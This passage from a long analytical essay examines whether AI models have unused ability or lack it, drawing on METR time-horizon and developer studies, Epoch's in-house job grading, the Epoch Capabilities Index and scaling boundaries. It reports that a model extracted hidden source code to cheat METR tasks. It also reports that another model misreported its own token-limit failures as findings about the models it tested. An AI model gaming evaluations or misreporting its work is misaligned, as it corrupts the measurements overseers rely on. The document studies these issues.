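where $B-S$ is missing ability and $S-R$ is unused ability. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, a good engineering team could get it to do 55% of the firm's tasks acceptably, and ordinary employees manage 30%. Missing and unused ability then account for 25 points each. With a larger elicitation budget the team might reach 65%, and ten points would move from missing to unused. Some of the dispute is therefore about how much effort one can reasonably expect of a firm.

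### OpenAI's sevenfold figure

In January 2026, OpenAI argued that AI models have abilities that users leave unused. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) presents this capability overhang as something the whole world should track. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), also from OpenAI, tries to measure it by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, who all have the same models and tools, a "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

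Part of that difference comes from power users sending more messages. They used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so they probably sent about two and a half times as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, and more than five times as many per message.

The sevenfold figure compares one group's use with another's. It doesn't show whether the answers were good, or whether the median user had work that more reasoning would have improved. OpenAI has described the figure in grander terms. *AI for self empowerment* calls it "thinking power", and Fortune (2026) quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying that the heaviest users draw on seven times "the amount of intelligence".

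Different needs could explain much of the difference in how people use AI. A programmer with a hard bug uses far more reasoning than someone who wants a polite email to a landlord, and both may get all the help they need. Habit probably matters too. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. They had access to these tools, and at least some of them probably had a use for them.

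The ratio would also be a poor way to track the overhang over time. It would stay at seven if everyone's use doubled, or if a new model could do twice as much and nobody changed their habits. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the most the tools can do. It also argues that the figure is conservative, since it leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and abilities available only through its programming interface.

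Who chooses to subscribe affects the comparisons between countries. Leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per Plus user as lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI points out that the $20 price of Plus is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually heavy users.

OpenAI's evidence about value comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The features may save time, or people whose work suits AI may both use more features and save more time. The survey also assumes that workers know how much time they saved, which is doubtful.

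OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that increased use would primarily benefit OpenAI, and that the company equates heavy use of reasoning with productivity. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Simo presents closing the gap as the way to become the leading AI company. Osborne (2026), who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries which don't use the tools risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse, and the accompanying report offers those countries partnerships with OpenAI. OpenAI's interest doesn't make the claim false, but it does mean that the sevenfold figure, which really measures unequal use, shouldn't carry much weight by itself.

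### Why a firm might wait

Microsoft also sells AI, but its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, is more cautious about how fast the gap will close. Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality* reports a talk in which Scott said that today's models can do more than people use them for, and that better models won't automatically bring rapid deployment. When code is written faster, slower work often still holds up delivery, such as connecting the new program to old systems and getting approval to use it. For example, if writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a new feature, making that part five times faster shortens the whole job by only 24%.

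Checking takes time too. Suppose a task takes an employee $h$ minutes, reviewing the model's version takes $r$ minutes, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. If the employee has to start again after a failure, the expected time with AI is $r+(1-p)h$, so the expected saving is

$$h-\big[r+(1-p)h\big]=ph-r.$$

With $h=60$, $r=20$ and $p=0.6$, the firm saves 16 minutes per task. If the review takes 40 minutes, the firm loses 4 minutes per task, even though the model succeeds on most tasks.

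Setup also takes time. A firm that does this task 200 times a year, with 20-minute reviews, saves about 53 hours a year at a 60% success rate. If connecting the files, training the staff and changing the procedures takes 80 hours, the project takes more time than it saves in the first year. At a 90% success rate, the firm saves about 113 hours, which is more than the setup takes. Either a better model or a quicker setup could change the decision. A manager who expects next year's model to need less setup may also have good reason to wait, which leaves ability unused in the meantime.

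Mollick describes the same problem in companies that have adopted AI aggressively. The largest gains go to very small teams, which finish projects that used to take dozens of people months. These teams also cause political infighting and arguments over how to coordinate everyone else. Mollick blames this largely on AI being a "single-player" technology, in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. If a company gives a powerful AI to 10,000 employees, it ends up with 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation.

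The evidence for this consists of conversations with executives. The small teams may also have the most capable people and the projects best suited to AI, so their results don't show what the rest of the company would achieve with the same freedom.

AI companies have tried to fix the single-player problem by adding AI to group chats and shared projects. Mollick recounts a five-month Google study in which over 20 working teams each had an AI agent with its own account that could act without being asked. The agents did a lot of useful work, but when someone casually asked about a poster's progress, an agent shared a draft that the poster's owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. Agents also kept contacting senior people about minor problems. Mollick thinks better prompts would help, but that the models also understand groups less well than they understand individuals. If he's right, some apparent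 organisational failures are partly due to missing ability in the model.

### Developers who thought AI saved them time

The best-known evidence against large benefits at work is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

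That error also matters for OpenAI's survey and most claims about time saved. If experienced people can get the direction of the effect wrong on work they know well, reports from thousands of office workers are weak evidence.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
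|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later result rules out zero effect. METR thinks both probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI had become harder to study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

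Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving would be about 22%, but if the developer withheld those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving would be 5%. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem affected, which limits the bias, but the missing developers and tasks may be the most interesting. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove some people away too.

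Time per task had also become a worse measure. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others chose different tasks when they had AI, or produced code of different quality.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration", but METR's longer post, which is the better guide, calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently predict to some extent where AI would help, though this analysis also lacks the tasks they withheld.

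A much larger estimate comes from Anthropic, whose staff reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic's staff are also about as well placed to use these tools as anyone. If the estimate is roughly right, it is good evidence of what is possible with strong support, but not of what happens at a typical software firm.

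### Code that passes the tests

The new lines of code may not be as good as the old ones, because a project's maintainers might reject code that passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards directly. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, which maintainers can merge into the official version or reject.

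METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing which changes came from AI. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With few exceptions, METR sent them only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate from about 35 percentage points to about 24. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the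 tests.

Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In others, the maintainer found that the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The tests had missed those faults, so strict reviewing doesn't explain the whole gap.

METR made the review more lenient by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. But the models were at a disadvantage because they got only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could probably solve many of the remaining problems, and explicitly does not claim that the models lack the ability to pass review. The study shows that a benchmark score overstates how much acceptable code a model produces unaided. In the equation, $B$ is well above what the models deliver in that set-up, but $S$ could be anywhere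 between the two.

METR's data provide hardly any evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates is widening. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but when METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A widening gap would matter to forecasters because it would mean that benchmarks were becoming more misleading.

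### Epoch AI's own jobs

Software tests are a fairly good guide to whether code works, but charts and research plans often have no such test, so Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, with one attempt and no human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

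Although the models met 65% of the requirements, Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones, so meeting 65% of them does not necessarily mean doing 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart.

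*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The combined benchmark score therefore barely reflected a difference that an employer would care about. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so whether a model is "good enough" depends on the standard applied.

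The finding that no model passed has two limits. First, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful but guarantees that the remaining ones look hard. Second, 11 tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general.

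### Methods, adoption and reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a way to distinguish these cases. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies. Its argument depends on separating three stages, where progress at one doesn't guarantee progress at the next: advances in AI methods, the applications developers build with those methods, and adoption, which spreads through an economy as people and organisations change how they work. For example, a new model that can produce good charts is an advance in methods, a charting tool built on it is an application, and adoption happens as organisations start using the tool routinely.

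Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI capabilities, to limit society's transformation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI recursively improving itself, but argues that even then no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

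This position overlaps with OpenAI's, because if organisations change more slowly than AI improves, some of its ability must be going unused. The two positions differ mostly on how quickly training, products and government programmes can change that. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but someone can consult a chatbot every day without their employer changing how work is organised.

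Unreliability makes it hard to tell unused ability from missing ability. A model that writes a good report six times in ten can do the task, and a benchmark that counts its best results may make it look ready for work. But an employee who has to check all ten reports may reasonably decide not to use it. If hardly anyone uses the model, an outsider could describe the ability as unused, because the model can write a good report, or as missing, because it can't do so reliably.

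### Three tests

One can still separate the explanations by asking what each predicts when something changes.

| Change | If ability is mostly unused | If ability is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, better support | Much more useful work | Little change |
| Better model, same support | Little change | More useful work |
| Good support, output judged by the employer's full standard | Mostly acceptable | Often needs substantial repair |

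"Support" here means files, tools, training, feedback and a sensible division of work.

The most informative experiment would keep the model fixed and improve the support around it, but nobody seems to have run it properly in a workplace. The scaffold results come closest. Changing only the software around Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score on CORE-Bench, so the model had a lot of unused ability on at least some research tasks. OpenAI also gives an anecdote about Fleurique Franke, a Dutch general practitioner who set up custom versions of ChatGPT to draft replies to patients from national guidelines. She checks the drafts, and the approach saves her an estimated third of her time. OpenAI chose the example and the estimate has no control group, but this is the kind of improvement we would expect if ability were going unused, because it required no new model and perhaps a few days of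 setup.

METR's merge study would be a good starting point for a real test. Researchers could return the maintainers' comments to the same models, allow two or three revisions, and count how many changes the maintainers then accept. If acceptance rose close to the level for human changes, missing feedback would explain most of the gap. Researchers would have to account for the maintainers' time, because a reviewer who explains exactly how to rewrite the code has done much of the model's work.

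When the support stays the same and the model changes, the evidence suggests that weaker results come from missing ability. METR's merge study used one scaffold throughout. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely improved, but many changes that would have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved code quality. At Epoch, the leading Claude model scored 65% in October and 82% in November, with no human help in either round. The comparison is rough, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch's working habits seem unlikely to explain a 17-point rise in a month.

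But a better model can also need less support. Fable 5.1 might also have reached 82% if a designer had looked at its first draft. An improvement from a new model therefore shows that ability mattered in that set-up, but it doesn't prove that the old model could not have done better with more support. METR's developer trials are also hard to interpret because the models, the tools and the developers' experience all changed between early and late 2025. For the ten returning developers, the first trial measured a slowdown and the later one found a probable speedup, but no one can tell which change was responsible.

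In both the code review study and Epoch's, the models did worse than their benchmark scores suggested when people judged the output by a full professional standard. This is the strongest evidence for the missing-ability view, but neither study gave the models good support. Few employers would judge a new employee on one attempt with no chance to ask a question. Still, some of the failures don't look like ones that more files or better tools would fix. GPT-6 Astra had the information it needed to identify its own token limit as the cause of the blank answers, but misinterpreted them anyway. A colleague could have pointed out the cause, but that would have supplied the judgement the task was meant to test.

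The answer is clearer for particular types of work than for the economy as a whole. At Epoch, frontier models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. A firm that gives its analysts only a chat window for such work is probably leaving much of the models' ability unused, and could find out with a trial of a few weeks. The models still fell short on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment would be informative, and buying more licences won't fix that.

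Many jobs mix work a model can do with work it can't. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many of them. If a model can do only nine of a report's ten parts, a person has to do the tenth, and usually has to understand the other nine to do it. The firm gets less than nine-tenths of the benefit until it finds a way to split the work. In that case the model has some unused ability and also lacks some it needs, so improving either the model or the division of labour would help.

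Epoch is a small organisation that was already testing AI on its own work. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable version of a basic chart, Epoch quickly began using it for that task in its daily work. A bank with the same task and model but a six-month approval process would still be making the chart by hand while it waited for approval.

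## How to measure what a model is able to do

To work out what it loses during that six-month wait, the bank would have to know how well the model could do the work. Three published measures help with the general question of what a model can do: the Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons and capability boundaries. None gives the capability stock $S$ for a particular firm's tasks at that firm's budget, so the bank would still need its own test.

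### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two models have often taken different benchmarks, and a benchmark can't separate models that score near 0% or 100% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to get round both problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of that work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its current form:

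$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, or its ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, $0.21\times4.6\approx0.97$, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, $0.08\times4.6\approx0.37$, which gives 59%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A ten-point increase in ECI therefore adds 47 percentage points to the ARC-AGI score and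 20 to the WeirdML score.

Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked highest at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three other models were within 1.5 points, too close to tell from the index which of the four was best. The leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5's interval spans five or six months of progress.

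The index captures broad ability on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, but it is harder to say what elicitation its scores reflect. Epoch AI runs some tests itself with consistent set-ups and takes the rest of the results from developers and outside leaderboards, where different models generally run in different scaffolds, as Ho and colleagues point out. Aigazine reports that the index now uses each model's strongest result across settings. That would bring it closer to $S$, but the budget $b$ would be whatever the strongest run used.

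Measured capability depends heavily on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant within two weeks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but Instant has an ECI of 143.6, compared with 158.7 for GPT-5.5 and 161.7 for Pro. The gap between Instant and the standard version is about 13 months of progress at the recent rate.

A single number also can't show that a model is stronger in some areas than in others. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A related analysis that they cite found a second dimension in the scores, called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra likewise nearly tied on the ECI but had very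 different results on Epoch's own jobs.

Specialised models fare worst on the ECI. DeepSeek Coder 33B scores about 96, the same as LLaMA-7B, a general model with about a fifth of its parameters. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, which are a better starting point for a buyer with a narrow use in mind.

Developers can also train their models towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far those models trail the leaders. A simple way to check any conclusion drawn from the ECI is to repeat the analysis on another scale. Gringras and Salahshoor used two other model rankings to check the lag they found in published studies, and the direction of the lag stayed the same.

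### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. METR pays skilled people to do its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, and $\beta$ is how much each doubling of that time hurts the model. When $t=h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Solving for an 80% chance gives

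$$t_{80}=h\times2^{-\ln 4/\beta}.$$

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for an 80% success rate, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.37. With a $\beta$ of 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours. The 80% figure is more useful to a company that needs reliable work.

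METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task may take the project's own staff much less time. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

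The measure covers self-contained software, machine-learning and security tasks that a computer can score. METR first elicits each model's abilities on a set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on every test task, up to a token and time limit. Because the elicitation is real but limited, the result is an estimate of $S$ for those tasks, and it is more dependable than most benchmark scores.

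The human completion times are more uncertain than METR's curve makes them look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but the time horizons took to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single horizon in hours.

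Even comparing models' time horizons needs care, because the same proportional increase can represent different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

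The more serious problem is that most of the tasks are too short to test the best models. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6 and an evaluator has thirty tasks that take people two hours. A model with a 20-hour horizon should solve about 26 of them, and a model with a 60-hour horizon about 28 or 29. Luck alone could easily produce that difference. Only longer tasks can distinguish the two models, and METR has few of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that for many of them, the time a person would need was guessed rather than measured. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the March estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, after METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting. In May, METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

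When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
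| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

Harding and Sharadin's account of capability favours discarding runs that exploit the test, because it does not count them as attempts at the task. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

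Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for ones of 16 hours to five days. These are expensive, because if three experts each spend 40 hours on a task, METR pays for 120 hours of skilled work to add one point to the chart. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A horizon of many hours on tasks that a computer can score is weak evidence about how well models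 do such open-ended work.

### Capability boundaries

A developer planning a training run has no model to test yet. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how well models with a given amount of pre-training compute can do after post-training. They collected scores for thousands of post-trained models on six benchmarks and fitted a curve near the top of the cloud of points:

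$$q(z)=y_0+L\,\sigma(a+\beta z).$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the pre-training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The curve starts at a floor $y_0$, rises with compute and levels off at $y_0+L$. It estimates the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models trained with that much compute do not exceed.

Zhang and colleagues fit a curve near the top of the models' scores, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle. They assign a penalty of 0.98 for every point by which a model's score lies above the curve and 0.02 for every point by which a score lies below. Because a miss above the curve counts 49 times as much, the curve with the lowest total penalty leaves about 2% of models above it. For $10^{24}$ operations, it gives 54% on the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems), 56% on MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) and 83% on IFEval (following instructions).

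Zhang and colleagues don't use the highest score at each level of compute because contaminated tests would distort it. One model built on the small Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH, while the next best with the same base scored 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but the model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", which suggests it may have been tuned to score well on benchmarks. A genuine improvement in training usually appears in several models, because other people copy it.

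To test whether the curves hold for later models, they divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve was within two points of the intended 98%. This measure barely penalises curves that are too high, because a curve far above every model would also be only two points off. Their other measure penalises curves that are too high as well as too low, and the curves did about a fifth better on it than a flat line that ignored compute. The curves also performed well on about 2,400 further models, some from as late as March 2026.

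Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring above the old curve. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%. The change on MATH shows how wrong a boundary can become when training methods change. It doesn't mean that the early models had 91 points of hidden mathematical ability, because the later models also had different pre-training.

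Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with base models that had no post-training. The base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, and well below it only on MATH and IFEval, which test mathematical reasoning and instruction following. Post-training added little on BBH and MuSR, which also test reasoning, so the paper's summary that base models are well below the boundary on reasoning is too broad. Test format may explain part of this pattern. MATH and IFEval require a written response, whereas the other tests are largely multiple choice, and a base model can pick an option without having learned to answer requests.

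A capability boundary describes what many developers, using the post-training methods of their time, got out of a given amount of compute across a population of models. Elicitation was uneven across base models. In the first period, the data include 167 models built on Llama 3 8B but only 26 built on the more expensive Llama 3 70B. Fewer people had searched for the best way to train the larger model, so the curve may well be too low at the high-compute end. All six benchmarks consist of short questions, so the curves also leave out agents, scaffolds and long runs.

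The same data allow a limited check for contamination. The AIME 2025 mathematics competition took place in February 2025. If developers then trained on its problems, later models should do better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older test, would predict. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better by this measure, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.15$). Modest contamination is still possible, and the check would miss any contamination that raised both scores equally.

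### When evaluators try harder with newer models

Each of these measures can mistake an evaluator's effort for a model's ability. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold for each model, which is the right way to estimate $S$. But if evaluators spend two weeks on this year's model and spent two days on last year's, some of the apparent progress is their own work. Let $\hat S(b)$ be the best score they found with budget $b$, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the old and new budgets. Then

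$$\hat S_{\text{new}}(b_2)-\hat S_{\text{old}}(b_1)=\big[\hat S_{\text{new}}(b_2)-\hat S_{\text{old}}(b_2)\big]+\big[\hat S_{\text{old}}(b_2)-\hat S_{\text{old}}(b_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the models at equal effort. The second is how much the extra effort would have added to the old model's performance, and measuring it requires retesting the old model with that effort.

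The error can also favor the old model. A new model often starts, as o1-preview did, in a scaffold that people have spent months tuning for its predecessors.

Retesting the same models can change their scores considerably. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new software for running them (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of these changes may come from the tasks rather than from effort, but comparing a new score for GPT-5 with an old one for GPT-4 would still have given the wrong rate of progress.

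Evaluators also differ in what they count as the model. When Claude Fable 5 came out, its safeguards refused some requests and sent others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a choice between a "pure" test of Fable 5 alone and a "practical" test that included refusals and the older model's answers. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, recorded a switch to the older model on about 8% of its tasks. The pure test is closer to measuring the capability stock, and the practical test is closer to measuring realised performance. Either test is legitimate, as long as evaluators say which one they used and don't compare one model's pure score with another's practical score.

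### A protocol, with an invented model

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a new model, Heron, can do with faults in accounting software, and how much better it is than its predecessor, Finch. Both models and all the numbers are invented.

The evaluator writes 260 repair tasks after both models' training data ended and keeps them private, so neither model can have memorised the answers. The tasks have the same mix of difficulty as the firm's real faults. Sixty are for development and 200 are for the final test. Hidden tests score each repair, and an experienced programmer reviews a sample of those that pass to see whether the firm would accept them.

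Before any tuning, 20 employees try the test tasks in the default product with their usual habits. This gives the realised performance.

The evaluator then sets three limits on computation per task: $0.50 (roughly what the product spends), $5 (typical of published tests) and $50. The evaluator runs Heron on the development tasks at all three limits, reads the failures, and finds that many are spurious in METR's sense, because the scaffold's time limit cuts off the firm's own tests. The evaluator removes that time limit, spends the rest of one week on other improvements, and freezes the set-up before running Heron on the 200 test tasks for the first time.

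Finch gets the same three limits as Heron, the repaired scaffold, and a week of work on its own weaknesses. Copying Heron's scaffold without that week would make the comparison unfair, because Finch may behave differently.

In the last step, the evaluator fine-tunes both models on correct repairs for the 60 development tasks and repeats the test at $50. This step is the most likely to reveal a hidden ability.

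| Set-up | Finch | Heron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default product, ordinary users | 26% | 31% | 5 points |
| $0.50 per task | 28% | 36% | 8 points |
| $5 per task | 38% | 55% | 17 points |
| $50 per task | 41% | 68% | 27 points |
| $50 per task, after fine-tuning | 46% | 72% | 26 points |

With 200 tasks, each score has a 95% margin of about 6 or 7 points. Because both models did the same tasks, we can estimate the difference between them more precisely than the two separate margins suggest. For example, if Heron solved 46 tasks at $5 that Finch failed, and Finch solved 12 that Heron failed, the difference would be 17 points with a margin of about 7. If each model had done a different set of 200 tasks, the margin would have been about 10.

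A test at $0.50 would have missed most of Heron's advantage, and employees using the default product would hardly have noticed it. Finch's score is nearly flat between $5 and $50, but Heron's is still rising. The evaluator should therefore report Heron's result as "at least 68% at $50", not as a maximum.

Suppose the firm had tested Finch a year earlier, at $5 but with the old scaffold, and got 33%. Comparing that with Heron's 55% would suggest a 22-point gain. Retesting Finch shows that 17 of those points come from the model and 5 from the evaluator's work on the scaffold.

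Fine-tuning raised Heron's score by 4 points and Finch's by 5, about what one would expect if both had learned the firm's conventions. A 25-point gain for Heron alone would have been a reason to look for a hidden or suppressed ability, though not proof of one. If a developer doesn't allow fine-tuning, the report should keep the fine-tuning row and mark it "not tested".

The finished report gives the whole curve for both models, with margins of error, alongside the score in the default product. It also describes the scaffold, the hours of work and the failed attempts. The margins of error cover only the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the test, and don't account for any better set-up the evaluator may have missed.

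### Is this too expensive for routine use?

At these limits, testing one model three times on 200 tasks could cost up to $11,100 in computation, not counting fine-tuning. Staff time may cost more. METR's ordinary evaluations take at least one or two weeks, and laboratories release models faster than that, so an evaluator who did full elicitation every time would fall behind. METR's page of time horizons listed three recent models that METR had not yet measured.

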